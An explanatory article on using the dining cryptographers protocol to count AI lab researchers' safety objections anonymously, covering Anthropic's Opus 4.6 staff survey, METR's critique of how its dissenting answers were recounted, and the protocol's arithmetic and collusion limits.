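# Anonymous counting of AI lab staff's safety concerns with the dining cryptographers protocol

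## How do AI labs find out what their own researchers think about a release?

The dining cryptographers protocol lets a group of people compute a joint result from their private answers without revealing who gave which answer, even to one another. The cryptographer David Chaum published it in 1988. In its original form, the group learns only whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. A variant that adds ordinary numbers gives a full count, so the group can learn that five people out of sixteen said yes without learning which five.

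Chaum's protocol could be used to poll the researchers who build advanced AI. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. Their employees know more about an unreleased model than almost anyone outside, and some worry about the consequences of objecting under their own names. A poll that produced a trustworthy count without revealing names might help both those employees and whoever has to decide. There is no public record of a lab or its staff running such a poll with the protocol. Labs do survey their staff by ordinary means, and Anthropic did so in early 2026 with enough documentation that outsiders can follow what happened to the answers.

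### Who knows a model before its release

Lab staff work with a new model for weeks before the public can. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, employees got access to an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to make sure that it would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic published the card on 7 April and announced that it would not offer the model to the general public, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. During the six weeks in between, only Anthropic's staff and some outside testers and partners had first-hand experience of the model.

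Few of those people take part in the formal decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from that February, describes the process. Specialist teams tested the model and wrote a report, which a separate internal team criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, then decided which level of safeguards the model needed. Everybody else's opinion reaches those two through conversation, internal chat or a survey, if at all.

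By late 2026 some of those opinions were reaching the press. In *AI employees sound alarm*, a November Axios report, Mills (2026) wrote that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the control problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited a recent model whose training it had delayed for security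 reasons.

When a reporter writes that "many" staff are worried, neither readers nor the lab's executives can tell from the article whether that means a twentieth of the researchers or most of them. People who agree to talk to a reporter have selected themselves, and a source "familiar with" a debate may not be an employee.

### What speaking up may cost

Lab employees asked for a protected channel well before these events. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them anonymously, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Among other commitments, the letter asked AI companies to set up a "verifiably anonymous process" through which staff could take risk-related concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with the relevant expertise. Staff could check for themselves that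 such a process was anonymous, whereas callers to a company hotline have to take the company's word for it, even if the hotline does keep their names secret. The letter was about individual reports rather than polls, but the same requirement applies to a poll.

In the most prominent recent dispute, OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous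 abilities, and answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't settle which account is right, but the effect on other researchers may not depend on the answer. A researcher wondering whether to object to a release sees that three safety colleagues lost their jobs for disputed reasons, which is probably enough to make some people more careful.

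It is much harder to say how many people stay quiet. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), an article on the technology site Tech.co, reports that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because raising it felt professionally risky. The figure comes from a survey by a firm called Movchan Agency and should carry very little weight here. The size and make-up of the sample are unconfirmed, so nobody can tell whom the 82% describes. "AI workers" could include people who build chatbots for banks. The question also combines safety with accuracy, so a worker who once kept quiet about an overstated benchmark figure would count as silent. Respondents mainly said they feared an industry blacklist or losing equity. Those are plausible motives for lab staff too, but the survey can't show how common they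 are at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 is better evidence about how a lab handles its staff's views, because both the company and an outside reviewer described it in detail. The survey was about a capability, not about whether to release the model. The answer mattered to the release because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed rules, requires stronger safeguards once a model's abilities pass certain thresholds. One threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that could do this might speed up AI development so much that the company's methods for assessing risk could not keep up.

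For earlier releases, Anthropic could rely on automated tests to show that a model was below the threshold, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them. One of the tests it passed requires a model to make low-level code run faster. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of an expert's work, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental setup. The company therefore based its determination "primarily" on a survey of its own staff, and called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

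Anthropic surveyed sixteen members of technical staff about Opus 4.6. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, but this one included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. Anthropic mainly asked whether Opus 4.6 would more likely than not be a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the software and tools around it. It set no pass mark in advance, but expected that a model past the threshold would draw many yes answers across most areas of the company's work.

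Eleven of the sixteen said such a replacement was unlikely within three months, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted all five people in the minority, explaining that several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes. Some had said, for example, that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or had given very low estimates of how much it sped up their own work. According to Anthropic, the conversations showed that each respondent had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The company reported the outcome as 0 of 16. To its credit, it printed the original split of eleven, three and two in the same document, which is how outsiders learned there had been a minority. It also warned that it expected such assessments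 to become "substantially more ambiguous" in future.

### What METR found

METR reviewed the argument that Anthropic built on this survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, a broader document on catastrophic risks. The report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold as defined. METR had access to the list of survey questions and to summaries of the follow-up conversations. As a condition of this access, Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but it did not ask for any redactions.

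One of the five had never directly answered the question in the follow-up. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed this in correspondence and added that the respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026), summarising its original review, objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It proposed a more accurate wording, in which one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR classed the miscount as a "significant" issue, the middle of its three grades, but dropped the point from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

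The difference between zero of sixteen and zero of fifteen is small, and how the five became zero matters more. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. If one of the eleven had also misread the question, say by imagining a stricter threshold than intended, the follow-up would not have caught it. The total could therefore fall but not rise, even if everyone acted in good faith.

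Anthropic gave two explanations for the changed answers: respondents had a different threshold in mind, or they grew more pessimistic on reflection. Correcting a misunderstanding about the threshold improves the data. Respondents who grew more pessimistic, however, changed their opinion while talking to a colleague who already knew their first answer. METR's worry that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a survey form applies mostly to this second case. METR graded the issue as minor and said it had no reason to expect that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone in this instance, though it had seen only summaries of them.

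METR's other complaints concern the questionnaire. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its opening lines described staff's answers as a main input on ruling ASL-4 "out or in". ASL-4 is the stricter level of safeguards that the threshold would trigger. The table with the crucial question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording might nudge staff towards understating the model's capabilities, though it called this problem minor too and didn't think it improper to tell people what a survey is for.

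The sample size got the same grade. The sixteen were not a random sample, but suppose they had been drawn at random from a large research staff and had all said no from the start. If a share *p* of the whole staff would have said yes, the chance of drawing sixteen people who all say no is (1 − *p*)^16. That chance falls below 5% only when *p* exceeds about 17%, so even sixteen noes would have been compatible with one in six of the staff saying yes.

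METR was more concerned about the answer options, a problem it graded as significant. The most sceptical option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen such answers would be consistent with everyone on the staff putting the chance at 1%, or with everyone putting it at 45%. A company that wants to rule out a dangerous capability would be reassured by 1% and alarmed by 45%, but it could not tell from the survey which was the case. METR recommended an option such as "very unlikely", with a stated chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. It also recommended neutral wording and a larger sample.

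METR also doubted that staff can judge such things well. Its controlled trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had left it sceptical that people give calibrated answers about AI's effect on their own work. The survey offers some support for this, since respondents' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Differences between their jobs may explain part of that range, but probably not all of it.

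METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this mainly on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. It rejected the claim that the evidence in Anthropic's report was enough to establish the conclusion. The case therefore shows that a process run by the employer turned five dissenting answers into a published count of zero, but not that the lab made a wrong decision by mishandling its staff's views.

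An anonymous count would have given a total of five, and that total would not have changed afterward. This would have protected the respondents who really did disagree, but any answers based on a misreading of the question would also have remained in the count, because nobody could have gone back to ask the respondents what they meant.

### Later surveys

Two months later Anthropic asked staff much the same question about Claude Mythos Preview. One of eighteen participants thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic published these raw figures. It wrote that it suspected they would fall after "a clarifying dialogue", as they had the last time, but that it had not held one this time.

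| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Date of system card | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Already a replacement | 2 | 1 |
| Could become one within three months | 3 (likely) | 4 (50% chance) |
| Contacted afterwards | 5 | none |
| Headline result | 0 of 16 | 1 of 18 and 4 of 18 |

The first-round answers are close, at five of sixteen and five of eighteen. Nearly all of the difference between the two headline results comes from the follow-up.

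The survey also mattered less to the April decision. Anthropic had since rewritten its policy, and the threshold now concerned a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short mainly on the basis of everyday experience of using the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this qualitative judgement from interactions with employees and from watching how research was going, so staff opinion still influenced the decision, but through one person's impression of it. Anthropic conceded that the basis for such a judgement is hard to show to others.

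Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has no heading for a staff survey. The part on automated research covers the model's shortcomings relative to human researchers, internal measures of how much AI is speeding up the work, the trend in capability scores, and tests by outsiders. Staff views may still have informed some of this, especially the list of shortcomings. The card also isn't evidence of what Anthropic did for later models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, released in November.

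Anthropic still polls its employees. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff, compared with 39% of American adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Employees can make such forecasts about AI in general without telling the chief executive to hold back a product.

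### Confidential and anonymous

In a confidential poll, a trusted organiser can connect each name with an answer but promises not to tell. The organiser might be a personnel department, an outside survey firm or a respected colleague. In an anonymous poll, nobody can make that connection, not even the organiser, although everyone may still know who took part.

By this standard the Opus 4.6 survey was not anonymous. Anthropic wrote to the five people who had given the minority answers, so somebody there could see who had answered what. That seems normal for a technical questionnaire about a model's abilities, and it let the company clear up what it took to be misunderstandings. Respondents might mind being identifiable if their answers conflicted with a planned launch date.

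A confidential poll may be good enough where staff trust the organiser. But it leaves a list of names and answers that a new manager may later want to see, an intruder may copy, or a court may demand. An anonymous poll leaves no such list. Its drawback, already visible in the Anthropic case, is that an organiser who doesn't know who said yes cannot ask any of them why. If the question turns out to have been ambiguous, the organiser can reword it and put it to everyone again, which at least treats those who said yes and those who said no alike.

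Suppose a lab is about to release a model and asks sixteen of its researchers, "Should this release be delayed?" These sixteen make up the roster, the fixed list of people entitled to answer. Five think yes and eleven think no. If they answer under their own names, the lab's management learns who the five are. If a trusted organiser collects the answers in confidence, management learns only that five people said yes, but the organiser learns their names. In an anonymous poll, management, the organiser and the participants all learn that five people said yes, and none of them learns how anyone else answered.

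## How does the dining cryptographers protocol work, and does it really give a count?

The dining cryptographers protocol can produce such a total without an organiser. The participants exchange random numbers in pairs, do a little arithmetic and publish the results. A poll needs the additive variant, which is easier to follow after Chaum's original odd-or-even version.

### Three diners and three coins

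In *The Dining Cryptographers Problem*, Chaum (1988) imagined three cryptographers at a restaurant. Their waiter tells them that somebody has arranged to pay their bill anonymously. The payer could be one of the three or the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. The diners respect each other's right to pay in secret, but they want to know whether the NSA is paying.

The three diners are Alice, Bob and Carol. Each pair flips a coin behind a menu, where only those two can see it, so each diner sees two of the three coins. Each diner then says aloud whether those two coins landed the same way or differently, but a diner who paid for the meal says the opposite of what they saw. An odd number of "differents" means that one of the diners paid, and an even number means that the NSA did.

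Suppose Bob paid. The coin between Alice and Bob lands heads, the one between Bob and Carol lands tails, and the one between Carol and Alice lands heads.

| Diner | Coins seen | Truth | Paid? | Says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | heads, heads | same | no | "same" |
| Bob | heads, tails | different | yes | "same" |
| Carol | tails, heads | different | no | "different" |

Only one diner says "different", and one is an odd number, so a diner paid. If Bob had not paid, he would have said "different" too, and the total of two, an even number, would have meant that the NSA paid.

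The rule works because the number of "differents" is always even when everyone tells the truth. Each "different" marks a change from heads to tails or back between one coin and the next. A trip round the table ends at the coin where it began, so the number of changes must be even. A single false statement adds or removes one "different" and makes the number odd.

Alice now knows that Bob or Carol paid and wants to know which. She sees two heads, and she heard Bob say "same" and Carol say "different". The only coin she can't see is the one between Bob and Carol. If it landed heads, both of them saw two heads, so Carol's "different" was false and Carol paid. If it landed tails, both of them saw one head and one tail, so Bob's "same" was false and Bob paid. The coin is fair, so heads and tails are equally likely, and Alice has learned nothing about which of them paid.

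Carol's case differs slightly because the two coins she sees don't match. Alice and Bob both said "same". If the coin between them landed heads, Bob's statement was false, and if it landed tails, Alice's was. Again, Carol would have to know the one coin she can't see to tell which.

The coins have to be fair. If the coin between Bob and Carol came up heads nine times out of ten and Alice knew it, she would be 90% sure that Carol had paid. She would be wrong in this round but usually right over many dinners.

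### Why the coins cancel

Computers can do the same with bits, using 0 for heads and 1 for tails. In place of "same" and "different", they use XOR ("exclusive or", written ⊕), which gives 0 when two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. For a longer list of bits, XOR gives 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even.

Each diner combines two coins with an answer, which is 1 for "I paid" and 0 for "I didn't":

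- Alice publishes 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 0 = 0.
- Bob publishes 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 0.
- Carol publishes 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 0 = 1.

The XOR of the three published bits is 1. Each coin affects exactly two of those bits, and any bit XORed with itself gives 0, so all three coins cancel however they landed. This leaves 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0, the XOR of the three answers.

The coin flips are masks, random secret numbers that two participants share, and the bit each diner publishes is a masked output. Chaum extended the scheme to any number of people. Each participant can share a secret bit with every other participant, then publish the XOR of those bits and their own answer. A group that runs the protocol or a variant is called a DC-net.

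### Odd or even is not a count

Chaum notes in brackets that his rule for interpreting the result assumes only one party paid for the dinner. If Alice and Bob had each secretly paid, Alice would have said "different", Bob "same" and Carol "different". The diners would have counted two "differents" and wrongly concluded that the NSA had paid.

Chaum states explicitly that any even number of ones gives 0 and any odd number gives 1, so the group learns only the parity (odd or even) of the yes answers. Unless the participants know in advance that there can be at most one yes, the protocol doesn't show whether *anyone* said yes or how many did, though people who remember only the story can easily think it does.

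Parity would be nearly useless to the sixteen researchers. Five yes answers would give a 1, but so would one or fifteen. A sixth yes would change the result to 0, the same result as if nobody wanted a delay or all sixteen did.

It is possible to get a count out of parity by brute repetition. Broadbent and Tapp (2007), in *Information-theoretic security without an honest majority*, designed a voting protocol that runs the parity calculation many times. In each run, participants who want to vote no enter 0. Those who want to vote yes enter 1 with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the group, and otherwise enter 0. If *v* people are voting yes, the chance that a run comes out odd is

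½ × [1 − (1 − 2/*n*)^*v*].

With sixteen people, the chance of an odd result is about 20.7% for four yes votes, 24.4% for five and 27.6% for six. After enough runs, the share of odd results shows which number is right. Telling five yes votes from four or six with confidence would take several thousand runs. Computers can handle that easily, particularly as the participants can publish all their bits in one batch, but the total is still only very probably correct. Broadbent and Tapp accepted this because they also wanted some protection against participants who cheat. A group that only needs a total can use a much shorter method.

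### Adding instead of flipping

Chaum noted in passing that the protocol also works with numbers larger than 1, but wrote that this "seems to offer little practical advantage". That was reasonable for Chaum's purpose, which was to let people send messages anonymously. In a poll, however, larger numbers make it possible to count the yes answers, rather than only learn whether their number is odd or even.

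*Unconditional Sender and Recipient Untraceability in spite of Active Attacks* (Waidner, 1989) sets out the general version. Each mask is a random whole number from 0 to *m* − 1, and all the arithmetic is modulo *m*, which means that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by *m*. Modulo 5, for example, 9 becomes 4. So does −1, because counting back from 0 wraps around to 4.

With XOR it didn't matter which of two participants used a shared coin in which way. With addition, one of them has to add the mask and the other has to subtract it. The participants therefore put themselves in some fixed order, such as alphabetical, and each computes

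masked output = answer + masks shared with later participants − masks shared with earlier participants (modulo *m*).

Each mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so adding up all the masked outputs cancels the masks and leaves only the sum of the answers. Waidner reverses the signs, but the sum is the same.

*m* must be larger than the number of people in the group. Four people can produce five different totals, from 0 to 4, so *m* must be at least 5. If they used 4, a unanimous yes would come out as 0. Sixteen people need at least 17. A larger *m* also works, and 100 might be more convenient for people working by hand. Chaum's original protocol uses *m* = 2, which makes adding and subtracting the same thing but is too small if more than one person might say yes.

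In this example of a complete round, four participants, A, B, C and D, answer 1, 0, 1 and 0. They use *m* = 5, and the six pairs have drawn the masks AB = 3, AC = 1, AD = 4, BC = 2, BD = 0 and CD = 3.

| Participant | Answer | Masks added | Masks subtracted | Result | Masked output (modulo 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3, 1, 4 | none | 9 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 2, 0 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
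| D | 0 | none | 4, 0, 3 | −7 | 3 |

The four publish 4, 4, 1 and 3. These add up to 12, which is 2 modulo 5, so two people said yes. XOR on the same answers would have given 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 0, the same result as if everyone had said no.

C's masks happen to cancel (3 − 1 − 2 = 0), so C publishes 1, which is also C's true answer. The others still can't tell how C answered, because only C knows that the masks came to 0. If they had come to 1, C would have published the same 1 after answering no.

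Each participant in effect adds one combined mask to an answer: 3 for A, 4 for B, 0 for C and 3 for D. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Networks* (2026), a paper on the theory of such schemes, lists two properties that the combined masks need. They must add up to zero, or the total would be wrong. Any smaller group of them must also be independent random numbers, so that nobody can work out one participant's mask from a few of the others. If a colleague made up four such numbers and handed them out in sealed envelopes, that colleague could unmask every answer. Drawing masks in pairs gives the participants numbers with the same properties without anyone having to see them all.

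This technique is now standard well outside voting. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) wanted to train a phone's text prediction on people's messages without collecting what any one person had typed. Their paper from Google, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, starts with Protocol 0, which is the same calculation as the table above but with long lists of numbers in place of single answers. Most of the rest of the paper deals with phones that drop out halfway, since a single missing output leaves uncancelled masks in the total.

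### What an observer can work out

Suppose the management of the four participants' company collects all the masked outputs. Like anyone else, it can add up 4, 4, 1 and 3 and learn that two people said yes. There are six possible pairs, and management wants to know which pair it was.

Management cannot tell whether A and C answered 1 or B and C did, because it doesn't know the mask between A and B. If A had answered 0, B had answered 1, and their shared mask had been 4 instead of 3, A's output would have been 0 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, which is 4 modulo 5. B's would have been 1 − 4 + 2 + 0 = −1, which is also 4. With everything else unchanged, the four published numbers would have been the same.

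The same is true of every other pair, and no pair fits the outputs better than another. Six masks with five possible values each make 5^6 = 15,625 possible settings, all equally likely. Whichever two people said yes, exactly 125 of those settings would produce the outputs 4, 4, 1 and 3.

Waidner proved this in general, and the proof extends the trick with A and B. You can turn any set of answers into any other with the same total by moving one yes at a time from one participant to another. Each move leaves all the outputs unchanged if you also change the mask between those two participants by one, up or down depending on their order. You can undo each change, so every setting of the masks that fits the first set of answers pairs with exactly one that fits the second. The two sets of answers therefore fit the published outputs in equally many ways.

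If *n* people take part, every set of answers with the right total has probability 1/*m*^(*n* − 1) of producing the observed outputs, which is 1/125 in the example. Sets with any other total have probability zero. Chaum had already proved the case *m* = 2 by a different method, and the formula gives the same result for that case.

An observer who knows the total therefore learns nothing more from the individual outputs. This guarantee is strong but narrow. If management already thought D was the most likely to want a delay, it would still think so after seeing the outputs, though learning that two people had said yes could change how strongly it suspected each person. The protocol also doesn't hide who took part or which number each person published. Participants can subtract their own answers from the total, so B, who said no, knows that two of the other three said yes. If the total were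 0 or 4, everybody would know how everybody had answered.

The proof also depends on several conditions. Every value of a mask must be equally likely, for the same reason that the diners' coins had to be fair. Only the two participants who share a mask may know it. If the two people in a step share no mask, the adjustment can pass through a chain of participants who share masks with each other, so the pattern of shared masks matters if some participants pool what they know. Everyone must also compute their output honestly, because the arithmetic doesn't prevent D from entering a 2.

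People are perhaps most likely to break the rule that each mask can be used only once. Suppose the four vote on a second question and keep their old masks to save time. A now answers no and publishes 0 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 8, or 3 modulo 5. Because the masks are the same and A's output has dropped from 4 to 3, anyone who compares the two lists can see that A answered yes to the first question and no to the second.

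### A hundred and twenty secrets

If every participant shares a mask with every other, *n* people need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 masks. That is 6 for four people, 120 for the sixteen researchers (each of whom holds 15), and 499,500 for a staff of a thousand.

The most secure method is for two participants to meet, shuffle seventeen cards numbered from 0 to 16, draw one, write the number down and put the card back. Sixteen people can form eight pairs at a time, so fifteen rounds would cover all 120 pairs. With everyone in one room, this would probably take less than an hour. Chaum proposed a similar method for longer messages, in which one partner tosses many coins in advance and gives the other a copy of the results on an optical disk. Today a memory stick would work, and it could hold enough masks for a great many polls.

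Masks like these give *unconditional* secrecy. Even an observer with unlimited computing power and time could not do better than the proof allows, because the published outputs don't contain the missing information. After the participants destroy their notes, it doesn't exist anywhere else either. *A Survey on Anonymous Communication Systems* (Shirali, Tefke and colleagues, 2023) calls systems of this kind impractical because they need random keys at least as long as the messages. That is a serious obstacle to exchanging documents or browsing the web, but it hardly matters in a poll where the whole message is a 0 or a 1.

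The convenient method is to derive the masks from public keys. In the classic technique, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, A picks a secret number *a* and publishes *g*^*a*, where *g* is a publicly known number and the arithmetic is modulo a very large prime. B picks *b* and publishes *g*^*b*. A then raises B's published number to the power *a*, B raises A's to the power *b*, and both get *g*^(*ab*). An eavesdropper who sees only the published numbers would have to work out *a* from *g*^*a*, and nobody has announced a practical way to do that with ordinary computers when the numbers are large enough. Each pair then feeds its shared secret into a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short secret into a long series of random-looking numbers. Bonawitz and colleagues produce their masks this way. If sixteen people each publish one key, all 120 pairs can produce masks for as many polls as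 they like without meeting.

However, the masks are now determined by information that anyone can copy. Somebody who could solve the hard problem would recover the secrets, recompute the masks and subtract them from the outputs. Waidner notes that tracing an answer becomes as difficult as the mathematical problem behind the generator, and that the secrecy is no longer unconditional. It is *computational*, which means it lasts as long as the problem stays hard.

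In *Anonymous one-time broadcast using non-interactive dining cryptographer nets with applications to voting*, van de Graaf argues that computational secrecy is not good enough for votes. Storage is so cheap that somebody will keep a copy of anything published in an election, and sooner or later somebody will break the cryptography. One example is a dictator who wins an election after decades of trying and then goes after people who voted for someone else in earlier ones. Van de Graaf concedes that computational secrecy may be enough for less important elections, but adds that people are bad at predicting how long a method will stay secure.

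Recent news strengthens the argument. In early December 2026 the NSA told operators of American national security systems to move faster to "post-quantum" cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the announcement, which gave as an additional reason that leading AI companies had reported discoveries affecting the security of some systems now in use. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common kinds of public-key cryptography. British officials confirmed the discovery but saw "no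 immediate threat".

Modern versions of Diffie–Hellman mostly use elliptic curves. The details of the discovery are still secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it would expose a poll that relied on these curves. The sixteen could agree on their masks with a post-quantum method instead, but Schneier points out that the available algorithms are all relatively new, and the secrecy would still be computational. Lab staff have a further reason for caution because they might want to hide an answer from the people who run their companies. According to the NSA, companies of this kind made these discoveries, so these employers are better placed than most to break an old poll.

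The cards seem well worth the trouble for sixteen people in one city, but the participants must exchange the numbers in person or on something they can hand over. If two colleagues send a perfectly random mask through an encrypted chat, anyone who has stored the chat may be able to read the mask later, so the secrecy is only computational. Derived masks are probably the only realistic choice for hundreds of people in several countries, and those participants should know that their answers may not stay secret for the rest of their careers.

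### Why collisions don't matter in a poll

Much of the research on DC-nets deals with two people sending messages at once, which isn't a problem for a poll. Chaum's diners went on to send each other whole messages by repeating the protocol and reversing their statements in the rounds where the message had a 1. This works only if one of them sends at a time. *Pepper* (2026), a recent design for anonymous broadcasting, still describes the basic DC-net as having one participant enter a message while all the others enter zero. If two people send at once, the masks cancel as usual and everyone receives the sum of the two messages. A 7 and a 12 come out as 19, which could equally be a 9 and a 10.

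Engineers call this a collision and have worked hard to avoid it. Chaum suggested that senders whose messages collide each wait a random number of rounds and try again, or that everyone first reserve slots anonymously. But in a poll, the participants want the sum of everybody's messages, so all sixteen can send at once and a single round is enough.

Early work on DC-nets already used anonymous counts to help sort out messages that had collided. Waidner describes a method, due to Andreas Pfitzmann, in which everyone who wants to send enters a 1 alongside the message, and everyone else enters a 0. The sum of these numbers shows how many people are trying to send, but not who they are. The lab poll is the same count, with a 1 meaning "I want to delay the release" instead of "I want to send a message".

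Researchers have also applied DC-nets to voting. *Another twist in the dining cryptographers' protocol*, by Bárász, Ligeti and colleagues, uses a boardroom vote as its example, which is about the right size for a group of lab researchers. Van de Graaf mentions earlier yes-or-no schemes that, like the additive poll, need only one slot for the whole electorate, but objects that a different kind of question requires a new design. His own protocol provides many slots, and each voter puts a complete ballot into one chosen at random. This allows any kind of answer, but collisions are possible again, and if two voters pick the same slot, both ballots are lost.

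A lab poll could offer a few fixed options. The participants would run one count for each option, with fresh masks every time, and learn how many people wanted to release now, to delay or to cancel. To let people also explain their answers in writing, they would need slots, reservations and a way of dealing with collisions, or a separate channel for comments.

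## Who could uncover an answer by working together?

One participant alone can't work out anyone else's answer from the masks, but several who pool the masks they know may be able to. Suppose that B, C and D in the four-person example want to know how A answered. Each of them shares one mask with A, so together they know all three of A's masks, which are 3, 1 and 4. They subtract these from A's masked output and get 4 − 3 − 1 − 4 = −4, which is 1 modulo 5, so A answered yes.

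The three didn't need the masks to work out A's answer. They know they answered 0, 1 and 0 and that the total was 2, so the other yes must be A's. As Chaum pointed out, no protocol can hide one person's answer if everybody else cooperates against that person.

C and D learn less on their own. After they subtract the masks they know, A's output leaves 4 and B's leaves 2. These add up to 6, or 1 modulo 5, so either A or B said yes. If the mask between A and B is 3, it was A, and if it is 4, it was B. C and D have no way of finding out which mask was used.

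### The key graph

Pooling masks and answers like this is called collusion. Chaum worked out what colluders can learn by drawing a *key graph*, a diagram with a point for each participant and a line between every two who share a mask. When the colluders and all their lines are removed, the remaining people form one or more connected groups, in which the lines link every member to every other, directly or through other members. The colluders learn each group's subtotal but nothing more about who in the group gave which answer, so its members are called an anonymity set.

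Chaum proved this for parity. Waidner extended the proof to addition for the case in which everyone outside the collusion stays connected. If they split into separate groups, the same reasoning applies to each group. The colluders can compute a group's subtotal because they know every mask it shares with them, and the masks shared within the group cancel. They can't learn more than the subtotal, because the same outputs could have occurred if a different member of the group had said yes.

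The easiest way to share masks is therefore also the least private. If fifteen researchers each share a single mask with the colleague who proposed the poll, that colleague alone can work out all fifteen answers.

At Chaum's dinner, each of the three diners shared a coin with both neighbours, so every pair shared one. If sixteen researchers in a ring each share a mask only with the person on either side, they need 16 masks instead of the 120 needed for every pair, and none of them can trace anyone alone. But any two who don't sit side by side can pool their masks to learn the subtotal for each of the two arcs between them. If an arc contains only one person, the subtotal is that person's answer.

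Chaum thought a ring might be adequate where neighbours were unlikely to gang up on each other. Seating people at random makes it harder for colluders to surround a chosen victim. Brunn and Tschorsch (2026), in *deZent*, analyse this for a network of electricity meters. It isn't a DC-net, since the devices that collect the readings pass a running total round a ring, but two neighbours can isolate the device between them there too. If *k* of a ring's *n* members collude, the chance that they occupy both seats next to a particular person is

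*k*/(*n* − 1) × (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 2).

With sixteen people, the chance that colluders sit on both sides of a particular person is just under 1% for two colluders, 6% for four and 27% for eight. If two colluders don't care whose answer they uncover, their chance of sitting on either side of someone is 2 in 15, or about 13%.

If every pair shares a mask, the key graph is complete, and removing some participants always leaves the rest connected. All fifteen colleagues would therefore have to cooperate to use the masks to isolate one researcher. Sixteen people who can meet have little reason to use a ring instead.

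Informers can expose someone else's answer without revealing their own. Chaum distinguishes a full collusion, whose members hand over all their masks, from a partial one, whose members hand over only some. On a ring, two neighbours can expose the person between them by each giving management only the mask they share with that person. Their other masks still connect them to everyone else, which keeps their own answers hidden. In a complete graph, exposing one person this way takes fifteen people.

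### How many people have to stay loyal?

Even in a complete graph, colluders can subtract their own answers from the total and learn everyone else's subtotal. Suppose fourteen of the sixteen researchers collude. If the other two have a subtotal of 0, both said no, and if it is 2, both said yes. If it is 1, the colluders can't tell which of the two said yes. When five of the sixteen said yes and the two outsiders are a random pair, the colluders learn both answers about 54% of the time.

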